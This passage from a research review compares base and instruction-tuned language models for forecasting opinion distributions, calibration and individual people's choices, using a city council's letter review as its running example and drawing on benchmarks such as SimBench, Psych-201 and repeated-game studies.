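Spectrum Tuning gave the lowest error in 9 of the 15 comparisons, but its average lead over the base models was small for Gemma and Qwen. Ordinary instruction tuning worsened calibration on all five tasks for those two models but improved it on four of the five for Llama. The effect of tuning therefore depends on how the developer tuned the model, even for predicting people.

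### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Reinforcement learning need not make a model overconfident if the reward depends on the probability it states. A reward for being right gives a forecaster no reason to distinguish between 60% and 90%, because both forecasts favour the same outcome. A proper scoring rule gives the best average score to a forecaster who states the true probability. Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, and lower is better on each. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecast of 60% has an average log loss of 0.67 nats, while a forecast of 90% averages 0.98. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

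Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used log loss to train a model to forecast news events. They generated 5,120 yes-or-no questions from past news and showed the model only articles published before each forecast date. The model reasoned, stated a probability and received a reward based on what later happened. They then tested it on later events, including 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting site:

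| Forecaster on the Metaculus questions | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.721 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.683 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.574 | 0.179 |

Before training, Qwen3-32B did slightly worse than a constant 50% forecast on log loss. Training cut its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104 and put it ahead of a model seven times its size. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model helped much less.

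Turtel and colleagues at Lightning Rod Labs call their starting model a "pretrained baseline", but it is a tuned reasoning model. Their experiment shows that a tuned model can learn to give better probabilities. It does not show how a true base model would have done.

The strongest assistants can have the same problem. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. The hypotheses concerned how drugs change gene activity, which genes cancer cells need, and how genetic variants affect traits. Half were true.

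Given one true and one false hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 would rate the true one higher about three quarters of the time. But their Brier scores were no better than that of a constant 50% forecast, mainly because their probabilities were too low. The low probabilities may partly reflect a reasonable prior that most proposed hypotheses are false. Instructing the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

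Igoe and colleagues then trained a much smaller tuned model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, using proper scoring rules. The best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and was also better than the frontier assistants at ranking hypotheses. The researchers did not train the assistants, so the study does not show how well they would have done with the same training. When the small model was trained on two areas of biology and tested on the third, its calibration carried over, but much of its ability to rank hypotheses did not.

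The researchers achieved nearly the same calibration with much less computation by fitting a curve that converts the probabilities a model states into the frequencies observed in past cases. The curve leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so it can't help a model rank hypotheses. The council could fit one to its reviewers' past verdicts. This option weakens the argument for base models wherever an overseer has outcomes to learn from, provided that the tuned model's probabilities still vary with the likelihood of the event. If the model gives every letter 99%, a curve can't identify the ones the reviewer will return.

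### Rewording the question

A forecast is also less trustworthy if it changes when someone rephrases the question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions from each of two factual datasets. They collected twelve answers per question, either all to one wording or two to each of six paraphrases. They then measured how often the model's answers varied less on a question it got right than on one it got wrong:

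| Model and dataset | One wording | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Base, Natural Questions | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| Chat, Natural Questions | 68.1% | 73.1% |

Paraphrasing barely helped the base model but clearly helped the chat model. This measure captures ranking, though the researchers call it calibration, so a model could score 100% while being far too confident about everything.

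Cox and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in answers came from the wording. With two wordings and six answers to each, the estimate would be about 17% even for a model unaffected by wording. On TriviaQA, it was well above that baseline for both models, at 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may differ. With either kind, the council could test a forecast by rephrasing the question several times, and average the results if they differ.

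### Calibrated about facts, wrong about opinion

Most of these tests measure how often a model is right, not how well its probabilities match how people's opinions are divided, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Suppose the council sends 100 letters. Residents split 60/40 in favour of calling a letter fair on 70 of them, and 60/40 against on the other 30. Two models forecast the answer "fair":

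| | 70 letters most residents call fair | 30 letters most residents call unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who answer "fair" | 60% | 40% |
| Model A's probability of "fair" | 70% | 70% |
| Model B's probability of "fair" | 60% | 40% |

Whether most residents consider a letter fair is a matter of fact. If Model A's 70% is its confidence that they do, the model is perfectly calibrated, because most residents consider 70 of the 100 letters fair. But as an estimate of the share of residents who would call a letter fair, 70% is wrong for every letter, by 10 points in the first group and 30 in the second.

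Model B predicts those shares exactly. But if we read its 60% as confidence about which side has the majority, the number is far too low, because Model B picks the right side every time.

Real models show a similar mismatch. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier found that the base models they tested were well calibrated on exam questions, but the base model they report on SimBench, the benchmark of human responses, scored only 7.7 out of 100. Its tuned version scored 18.2, and the best merge scored 20.4. Qwen3 shows the opposite pattern. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* reports that tuning improved its calibration, but Sorensen and colleagues found that tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's error in predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey from 0.020 to 0.191. These two studies prompted the models differently, which may account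 for part of the contrast.

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues also applies less well to opinion questions than to trivia. Pretraining fits a model's probabilities to the text that comes next in documents, and the people who write those documents are not a representative sample of the public. Even on factual questions, Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, because it differs too much from the training text. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on it, but their model could see the possible answers.

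Calibration is also an average, so it can hide errors about particular groups. Suppose a third of residents own cars, and 20% of car owners call the letter fair, compared with 80% of everyone else, so that 60% call it fair overall. A model that gives "fair" a probability of 60% for every resident is perfectly calibrated across the population, but it would not show the council that most car owners object.

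## Which models reproduce the spread of opinion in a population

If 40% of residents would object to a letter, the council needs a simulated population in which about 40% object too. The first systematic tests of silicon sampling used a base model, GPT-3. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle, Busby and colleagues ran three studies on it and concluded that it met their four criteria for "algorithmic fidelity", their term for how accurately a language model reflects the attitudes of different groups of people. In one study, GPT-3 received descriptions of respondents to a 2016 American election survey and predicted how each had voted.

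Votes were fairly easy to predict, though, because the descriptions included party and ideology. A model could get most of them right just by knowing that strong Republicans usually vote Republican. Ahnert and colleagues repeated this study with newer models and found that the hardest respondents to predict were those who broke the pattern, such as a self-described strong Democrat in California who voted for Trump. The council's description of a resident is unlikely to contain anything that predicts their opinion of a letter as well as party and ideology predict a vote.

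### Confident answers and near-random ones

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with American public opinion on 1,498 Pew survey questions. It measured similarity from the models' token probabilities, using a form of Wasserstein distance. Models tuned on human feedback matched the public less well than base models did. The tuned model text-davinci-003 tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups; for example, its answers gave President Biden an approval rating of more than 99%. Tuning also shifted the models towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans.

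The base models did not do well either. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the surveys was closer to overall public opinion than any of the nine models was. Base models might have matched the public better than tuned ones because they contained more information about how opinion divides, or just because they spread their probability more evenly across the answers.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found strong evidence for the less flattering explanation. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey and compared the answers with those of about 3.2 million people. The questions cover facts such as sex, health insurance and whether the person has given birth in the past year.

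All the models showed "A-bias", a tendency to favour whichever answer carries the letter A. The researchers corrected for it by asking each question with the answers in many different orders and averaging the results. For example, a model that always gives A a probability of 80% forecasts 80% "yes" when "yes" comes first and 20% when "no" comes first, which averages to 50%. After this correction, the tested models gave every option a nearly equal share. That is about right for sex, but it does not reflect the fact that most people have not given birth in the past year.

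A model that gives near-equal shares to each answer will most resemble whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that this explains much of the apparent similarity between models and particular groups, including on the opinion surveys used in earlier research. Their finding also weakens the conclusion that can be drawn from Santurkar and colleagues' comparison, because an even split is often closer to public opinion than a confident forecast. Tuned models can therefore score worse even if base models contain no more information about the public. The SubPOP results for the two versions of Llama 2 7B fit this pattern.

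The standard prompt contained only the question, with no description of a respondent, but other prompt formats gave similar results. Models above 70 billion parameters were an exception, because instruction tuning tended to bring their answers closer to the census data.

### SimBench

Hu and colleagues built SimBench, which tests models on 20 datasets, including political surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes. The participants came from more than 130 countries. Each prompt describes a group, such as American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, and asks a multiple-choice question.

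Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a tuned assistant, scored highest of the 45 models, with 40.80 out of 100. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.90. Ten models scored below zero, meaning they were less accurate than a forecast that gave each answer an equal share.

The gap of 25 points between the two leaders does not measure the effect of tuning, because Claude's base model is not public. Models available in both versions give a fairer comparison:

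| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.84 | −12.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.92 | 20.75 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.12 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.56 | −21.36 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.83 | 9.59 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.90 | 18.32 |

Of the benchmark's 13 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned version scored higher in all six with at least 14 billion parameters, and the base version scored higher in six of the seven smaller pairs. Tuned models also improved more with size. Base models generally improved too, but less reliably, and Llama 3.1's base version scored lower at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

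The results for OLMo 2's intermediate versions only partly fit the theory that preference training makes models worse at reproducing the spread of opinion. The 13-billion-parameter model's SimBench score fell from 13.83 to −20.54 after instruction tuning, then recovered to 9.42 after direct preference optimization. The 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 15.90 to 11.28, then rose to 19.80. Only the smallest of the three models got worse with preference training. But tuned models take SimBench by writing out percentages, and preference training could improve that skill while narrowing the answers a model gives as a respondent.

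Even a perfect forecaster would not score 100 on every dataset, because some of the human results come from few people. The 500 questions from Choices13k, which ask people to choose between gambles, come from a set with an average of 17 answers per question. If the population were evenly split between two gambles, the share of 17 people choosing either one would typically differ from 0.50 by about 0.10 by chance.

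Models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions and personal circumstances, and worse at predicting choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. On a test of Machiavellian attitudes, a set of conspiracy theories and the ratings of jokes, even the leading models often did worse than giving every answer an equal share. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment training makes it harder for models to simulate unusual or disapproved views. This is plausible, but these results can't separate the effect of tuning from the difficulty of the questions, because the five leading models are all tuned and the benchmark includes none of their base versions.

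### Scores for current models

The leading models on SimBench date from early 2025, and later assistants would probably score higher. Among eight of the models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a demanding exam on which models have since improved. More reasoning before answering probably would not help much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with a reasoning budget (39.46) than without one, and o4-mini's score rose only from 27.77 to 28.99 when it reasoned for longer.

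The Chiron experiments showed that GPT-6 Sol and its rivals still simulate participants whose answers vary too little. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2026) compared people's views on which statements are common sense with those of simulated populations. The best simulated population's views correlated at 0.43 with people's, whereas those of two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60 with each other. Combining all the models improved the forecast but explained only 36% of the variation between statements.

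### Why divided questions favour base models

SimBench's formula affects how to interpret its best-known result. In the earlier 50/30/20 example, the base model scored 70 and the assistant −140 when we scored that question alone. SimBench instead divides by an average for the whole dataset. If that average is 0.335, as it is across all of SimBench's general-population questions, the base model scores 85 and the assistant −19, but a forecast of equal thirds scores 50.

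A model can therefore score well on a question that divides people by spreading its forecast evenly across the answers, even with no information about those people. The same forecast would score well below zero on a question where nearly everyone agrees.

Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by normalized response entropy, which measures how much people disagree, and calculated how much tuning changed the score at each level. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. Above that level, the base models did better.

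For a question with two answers, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24. The council planned to send a letter to a human if at least a quarter of residents would object, so its threshold is almost exactly where base models start to outperform tuned models as entropy rises. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97, well inside the range where base models do better.

The correlation between entropy and the benefit of tuning was −0.942, which is so strong partly because Hu and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of questions, removing most of the variation between individual questions. An analysis of individual questions found the same pattern. As entropy rose from zero to one, the distance between forecast and reality fell by about 0.25 for base models and rose by about 0.10 for tuned ones.

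Some of this pattern would appear even if base models were only guessing, because near-equal shares are accurate when people divide evenly and inaccurate when they agree. The base models in SimBench did better than pure guessing overall, with scores of up to 15.90, so their forecasts reflected some information about the groups. But their advantage on divisive questions comes from both that information and a general tendency to spread probability across the answers. This tendency would help the council less, because a model that forecasts a near-even split for every letter can't identify the controversial ones.

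Hu and colleagues also estimated how much of tuning's effect comes from narrowing the forecasts. They used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a change into a part that passes through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. Here the intermediate variable was the entropy of the model's forecast:

1. Tuning lowered the normalized entropy of the forecasts by 0.11 on average.
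2. With other factors held constant, one unit of forecast entropy was worth 15.60 points.
3. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives a loss of 1.74 points from narrower forecasts.
4. The rest of tuning's effect was a gain of 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72.

SimBench attributes the gain of 6.46 points to better instruction-following and a better grasp of the described group. However, it asked only the tuned models to write percentages, so the gain could come from that method instead of the tuning. The loss of 1.74 points is also specific to written percentages, and doesn't measure how much tuning narrows a model's answers when it plays a respondent.

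### How far the method decides the winner

Hu and colleagues tested their choice of method by scoring several tuned models on both token probabilities and written percentages. Written percentages scored much higher for every model, and many token-probability scores were far below zero. Base models would probably have won most comparisons if the benchmark had used token probabilities throughout.

Meister and colleagues give the size of this effect on three sets of questions, covering American politics, values in different countries, and which books people would like to read. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two Claude models and Llama 3 70B, all of them tuned. Some prompts named only a group, and others also gave its real answers to five similar questions. The table shows the average total variation distance for two of the models:

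| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Written percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| Sequence of 30 simulated answers | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Token probabilities, temperature adjusted | 0.273 | 0.469 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| Equal shares | 0.363 | 0.363 |

On a scale like SimBench's, GPT-4 would score about 37 when it writes its estimates as percentages and about −52 when the estimates come from its token probabilities. That difference of almost 90 points is much larger than the 25 points between SimBench's best assistant and its best base model.

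The adjusted temperature flattened both models' token probabilities, which made GPT-4's usable but improved Llama's little. GPT-4's original probabilities were apparently overconfident but still contained useful information about the less popular answers.

Another tuned model was similarly overconfident on a five-point scale. Ye and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B four versions of a person's notes, each describing more organised habits than the last, and calculated the model's expected rating of how much that person would enjoy keeping employee records. The ratings were 1.12, 1.11, 1.25 and 4.96. They barely changed when the evidence was mixed, then jumped from one end of the scale to the other. After the model was trained on human data, its ratings were 2.26, 2.87, 3.57 and 4.35.

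*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared tuned models with their base versions as simulated respondents, which SimBench did not do. The tuned models did worse in every model family tested. The gap grew with each stage of tuning and was larger in models that tuning had changed more. On more than half of the questions in a public-opinion benchmark, a tuned model gave the same answer every time it played the same person.

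Yet asking the model to describe the whole distribution in one reply cut the error by more than half compared with averaging the answers of many simulated people. Varying the prompt for each simulated person reduced it by only 21%. Tuning had damaged the models' ability to reproduce the population's spread of opinion through simulated individual answers, but left their knowledge of that spread largely intact. This fits the scores of the larger OLMo 2 models, whose written forecasts improved with preference training.

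Ahnert and colleagues tested eight methods by generating 32 million simulated answers to four American and German surveys. All ten of their models were tuned, so the results can help someone decide how to use a tuned model, but not whether to use one instead of a base model. Asking the model to write percentages ranked first or second on three of the four surveys for predicting how each subgroup's answers were divided. Using token probabilities generally did worse, and adding written reasoning did not consistently improve the predictions.

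Supplying the words "My answer is" fixes part of the problem with token probabilities, but not on every survey. On the American election survey, it made them almost as accurate as written percentages. Compared with asking the model to choose a single answer, token probabilities with those words reduced the error by 0.044, and written percentages reduced it by 0.048. On a German election survey from 2017, supplying those words increased the error by 0.026, while written percentages reduced it by 0.108.

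Written percentages also changed less when the researchers reversed the order of the options or replaced their names with letters. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, consistency in predicting the same person's answer was 0.60 with written percentages and 0.27 with ordinary token probabilities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A council that reads token probabilities from a tuned model might therefore get a different forecast just by listing "unfair" before "fair".

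If the overseer needs individual answers and not only percentages, it can request many in one reply. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that GPT 5.4 matched human data better, and needed less computation, when it produced many simulated respondents at a time than when it used slower methods. This may work because the model's earlier answers are in its context, so it can vary the next ones, whereas in separate requests it gives its most likely answer each time.

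In most of these tests, a large tuned model that writes out percentages forecasts opinion better than a base model. A base model is the better choice if the overseer needs each simulated resident to answer separately and no purpose-trained simulator is available. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compares base and tuned models for simulating opinion, divides the work similarly and instructs tuned models to estimate the percentages for a named group.

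Suh and colleagues got poor written forecasts from base models. This is a disadvantage in practice, but it doesn't show that base models contain less information about public opinion.

### Forecasts of average effects

An overseer may only need to know which of two letters will be better received. Researchers test models on this kind of question using survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read different messages and then answer the same questions. They ask the model to predict the effect, which is the difference between the groups' average answers.

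In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They prompted GPT-4 to answer in the role of many different Americans, then predicted each effect by comparing its average answers across conditions. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, which was at least as good as human forecasters' predictions.

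The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It addresses the worry that the results were in GPT-4's training data by showing that the correlation between predicted and actual effects stayed high for studies not yet published or posted online when that data ended. The paper also tests predictions for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions at once. Those correlations were lower, but similar to those of experts' combined forecasts.

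However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, which a correlation doesn't show. If three letters raise approval by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect even though every forecast is three times the true effect. The council could rely on such a model to choose the best letter, but not to decide whether the improvement justifies the cost of rewriting the letter.

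A model can also predict the average effect correctly without reproducing the spread of opinion. Suppose residents rate the original letter 3 out of 5 on average and a new version 3.5, with some residents giving each letter a 1. A model could predict that everyone rates the original 3, and that half rate the new version 3 and half rate it 4. It would get the 0.5-point effect exactly right but miss all the residents who gave a 1.

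More capable models seem to be much better at these forecasts. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked two tuned models to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Neither this study nor the work by Hewitt and colleagues shows how well a base model of similar capability would do.

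Models are weaker at predicting who will respond to a message. *The AI interviewer*, a study of AI-led interviews, summarises an experiment by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 simulated the participants in 154 psychology studies. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the size of one effect depends on another factor. The council would be looking for an interaction if it asked whether mentioning the night bus reassures people without cars more than it reassures drivers.

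According to the literature review in *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78% of published field experiments in economics and social science, but was less accurate on studies about gender and those set outside Western countries.

### Errors about particular groups

Hu and colleagues asked the five leading models in SimBench to forecast the answers of groups as well as whole populations. They then compared each model's scores on the same questions with and without the group's description. All five did worse on groups, by between 1.27 and 4.61 points on average. The loss depended on how the prompt defined the group:

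| Group defined by | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religion | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Urban or rural home | −3.17 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

These losses are probably near the upper end of what an overseer would see, because Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most. But the models lost the most accuracy on religion and politics, where an overseer may especially want to know which group will object.

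The five models were all tuned, but SimBench's results for other models suggest that base models do no better at this. On the questions about groups, OLMo 2 32B had an average total variation distance of 0.297 as a base model and 0.260 after tuning, compared with 0.362 for giving every answer an equal share. The gap between the two versions was much smaller on general populations, at 0.271 and 0.263. This comparison is rough because the two sets contain different questions, but it fits the SubPOP finding that naming a group barely steered a small base model towards that group's answers.

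Some groups are poorly represented whichever kind of model one uses. Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine of their models matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons especially badly. Describing the group in the prompt usually helped a little, but the models still represented some groups better than others.

A simulated population can also have roughly the right spread of answers without containing distinct people. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested for this with an experiment in which people had twice chosen the colour they associated with each of 199 words. Two choices by the same person were generally more alike than choices by different people, which shows that individuals have associations of their own. If a model draws every answer from one shared distribution, two answers from the same simulated person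 will differ, on average, as much as answers from different simulated people.

None of the ten 7-billion-parameter models in the study reached human levels of diversity on this task or on a second one about which animals or politicians are most alike. Preference-tuned models were generally less diverse than versions with only instruction tuning. Raising the temperature would be an unreliable fix because it also makes each simulated person less consistent. Only one of the five model pairs included a true base model, so the study is better evidence that preference training reduces diversity than that base models preserve it.

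Hardly any of this evidence concerns groups defined by several characteristics at once. SimBench describes groups by one characteristic at a time, because too few respondents share several to give a reliable result. If the council cares most about older residents on low incomes who depend on a car, it would have to survey some of them to find out whether any model predicts their answers.

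## Which models predict people's choices and judgments

A model can forecast how residents will divide without predicting any one resident correctly, but forecasting a reviewer's verdict requires predicting one person's decisions correctly. Two studies from 2026 compared how well base and tuned versions of many open models predict individual people's decisions. Base models did better overall in both, but one study found that tuned models are better at predicting one-off decisions.

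### Psychological experiments

Binz and colleagues collected transcripts of hundreds of psychological experiments into a dataset called Psych-201. It contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 people, 3.5 times as many as in the collection used to train Centaur. In one experiment, participants see strings of letters such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk", and press one key if the string is an English word and another if it isn't. The researchers compute the surprisal of each response given the transcript up to that point, including the person's earlier responses.

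One study compared base and tuned versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models. It expressed the difference in loss for each experiment as Cohen's d, then averaged over experiments. Tuned models predicted people worse by 0.11 after instruction tuning, 0.14 after reasoning training and 0.07 after training to handle images. The base version predicted people better in nearly every direct comparison.

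These effects are very small. If the losses follow bell curves, a d of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen loss from the tuned model would be higher than one from the base model 53% of the time, compared with 50% if tuning made no difference. If the losses had a standard deviation of one nat, the tuned model would typically give a person's actual response about 10% less probability than the base model would. The effect is consistent, but using a base model would improve an overseer's predictions only slightly.

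In experiments with fixed options, Binz and colleagues found that tuned models also picked people's actual responses less often than base models did, so overconfidence alone can't explain the tuned models' higher log loss. If 60% of participants choose the left-hand option and tuning moves a model's forecast from 60/40 to 90/10, its log loss rises, but it still favours the left-hand option and is still right 60% of the time. The lower accuracy shows that tuning changed which response the models rated most likely, as well as how strongly they favoured it. The test doesn't show how much of the gap in loss comes from overconfidence, which the researchers could have estimated by raising the tuned models' temperature.

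The prompt format doesn't explain the gap either. Putting the transcripts in the chat template that developers use for tuning made the tuned models' predictions worse, especially Qwen3's. The main results therefore use plain transcripts, which worked better for both kinds of model.

The gap has grown in successive generations of Qwen models. For instruction-tuned versions, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same period, so the tuned models may have improved too, but more slowly. The trend is consistent with developers spending a growing share of computation on tuning, but it comes from one developer's models.

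Tuning also did more damage in some areas than in others. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, the average effect was 0.18 for language experiments, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models are especially good at language experiments because they are models of human language, and that reasoning training replaces human shortcuts and biases with correct answers.

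### Descriptions of a person and records of their decisions

The researchers also used Psych-201 for a large test of whether persona prompts help models predict individuals. Before each transcript, they put a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. The interviews barely changed the fit, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 (slightly worse) to d = 0.02 (slightly better). This was true of both base and tuned models, even in experiments on how behaviour changes with age.

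Such facts may still carry information about people. The model already had the person's earlier responses in the transcript, which may have left little for a description to add. A description might help more in predicting someone's first response than their fiftieth.

Other results suggest that a person's other answers are more useful for prediction than a description of the person. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models could predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire. The best accuracy was 32.4% when models were given only the person's demographics, and 49.0% when they were given the person's answers to all the other questions.

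The most relevant test for oversight is *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which predicts how particular reviewers will judge chatbot replies. In the study, 32 trained annotators compared pairs of replies, choosing one or declaring themselves neutral, and then explained their decisions while watching a replay of their work. Four tuned models tried to predict each annotator's other judgments from up to eight of these examples. The largest gain in accuracy over the same model without examples was 9.9 percentage points. This was the best result from 64 combinations of model, example type and number of examples, so a typical gain would be smaller.

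The annotators' explanations improved the predictions most, while records of where they had clicked and how long they had looked often made the predictions worse. Annotators who often disagreed with the majority were harder to predict, and neutral judgments also affected how predictable annotators were. The city council's log contains the reviewer's reasons as well as the verdicts, so it already has the most useful kind of information. The study's "Base Judge", the model given no examples, is also a tuned model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a base model would learn more from the same examples.

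### Repeated games and one-off decisions

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of repeated game:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide some money, which loses value each round.
- In persuasion, a seller describes a product over 20 rounds, and the buyer must decide each time whether to believe the description.
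- In negotiation, a buyer and seller exchange price offers, and either can leave to trade with someone else.
- The matrix games are the prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, each played for ten rounds. In each round, both players choose between two options, and a table gives the payoffs.

The people played against language models. Nobody told them this in the first three games, but in the matrix games they knew their opponent might be artificial.

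The prompt contained the rules and the history of the game, and ended partway through a structured record, just where the decision would appear. The researchers read the token probabilities for the possible decisions and calculated how strongly they correlated with what people did. They then counted which version of each model had the higher correlation. For comparison, they ran similar tests on one-shot matrix games and on choices between lotteries:

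| Type of decision | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 to 22 at predicting people's choices in the repeated games. They lost 4.1 to 1 in the one-shot games, across all 12 types of game tested, and 2.2 to 1 on the lotteries.

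The size of the first result depends partly on which comparisons the researchers counted. They left out a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid decisions, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. These rules removed more than half of the 480 possible comparisons in the repeated games. With every comparison included, base models won 380 to 100, a ratio of 3.8 to 1 instead of 9.7 to 1. Shapira and colleagues say that the base models' lead is statistically significant under every rule they tried, but their results for persuasion include scores of 40 to 28 and 39 to 28, which could be due to chance.

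A count of wins also doesn't measure how accurate the predictions are. At least one model reached a correlation of 0.5 in only four of the 480 comparisons. A correlation of 0.45, typical of the better base models in bargaining, accounts for about 20% of the variation in people's decisions.

The tuned models sometimes did very badly. For bargaining, Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 as a base model and −0.27 after tuning, so the tuned version tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people refused than when they accepted. Overconfidence wouldn't normally cause this, because it exaggerates a model's predictions without reversing their order.

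The researchers tested whether the prompt format had favoured base models. In the main comparison, base models received plain text and tuned models received their chat template. Base models still won 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both received the template. The format therefore seems to explain part of the original ratio, but not why base models won.

The researchers also varied the prompt's wording, for example by telling the model to predict what a participant had decided, or by describing the player as selfish or fair-minded. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across the ten wordings that produced usable results.

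Four other formats failed. When the prompt ended with "Answer:" or just "I", base models put less than 10% of their probability on valid decisions, compared with about 90% with the structured record. Ending with "The decision is:" worked only slightly better, and removing the players' dialogue also left too few usable pairs. The council's survey prompt ends with "Answer:", so the overseer should check how much probability goes to "fair" and "unfair" before rescaling. If the two words together get only 5%, the rescaled forecast may mean very little. The review log is less likely to have this problem, because its ten earlier verdicts show the model what kind of word comes next.

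The reversal in one-off decisions could partly reflect differences between the datasets. The repeated games test predictions of each person's decision, whereas the other two tests compare predictions with the share of people who chose each option. The first round of each repeated game gives a cleaner comparison because it comes from the same dataset as the later rounds, but the players have no history yet. Tuned models won the first round of bargaining 61 to 32. They also led in negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), but those margins could be due to chance. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

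This may explain why Psych-201 shows such a small effect for economic games. It includes the repeated matrix games and the one-shot games that Shapira and colleagues used, so its average combines decisions that base models predict better with decisions that tuned models predict better. The overlap also means the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

The council's tasks include both kinds of decision. Appealing a parking fine through several rounds of letters resembles a bargaining game, so a base model may better predict when a resident will give up or retaliate. A reviewer who reads one letter and approves or returns it makes a one-off judgment against a standard, which is closer to the cases where tuned models did better.

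### What open models can show about the strongest assistants

BehaviorBench tests much stronger models, but all 20 are tuned or purpose-trained. Its tasks include predicting people's moves in economic games, their answers to the personality questionnaire and their personality scores. Claude Opus 5 ranked first at predicting individuals and Gemini 3.1 Pro second. That ranking also counts some tasks that don't involve predicting people, such as an economics contest. Still, leading assistants had the best result on seven of the eight tasks that involve predicting people.

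Their predictions were still far from accurate. In repeated games with moves on a scale from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 5 missed by 17.7 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol missed by 22.0, which was no better than Qwen3-4B, a far smaller tuned model.

Centaur ranked 18th at predicting individuals but second at reproducing the distribution of a population's responses. Its predictions varied 93% as much as people's responses did, compared with 53–70% for the leading general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues examined.

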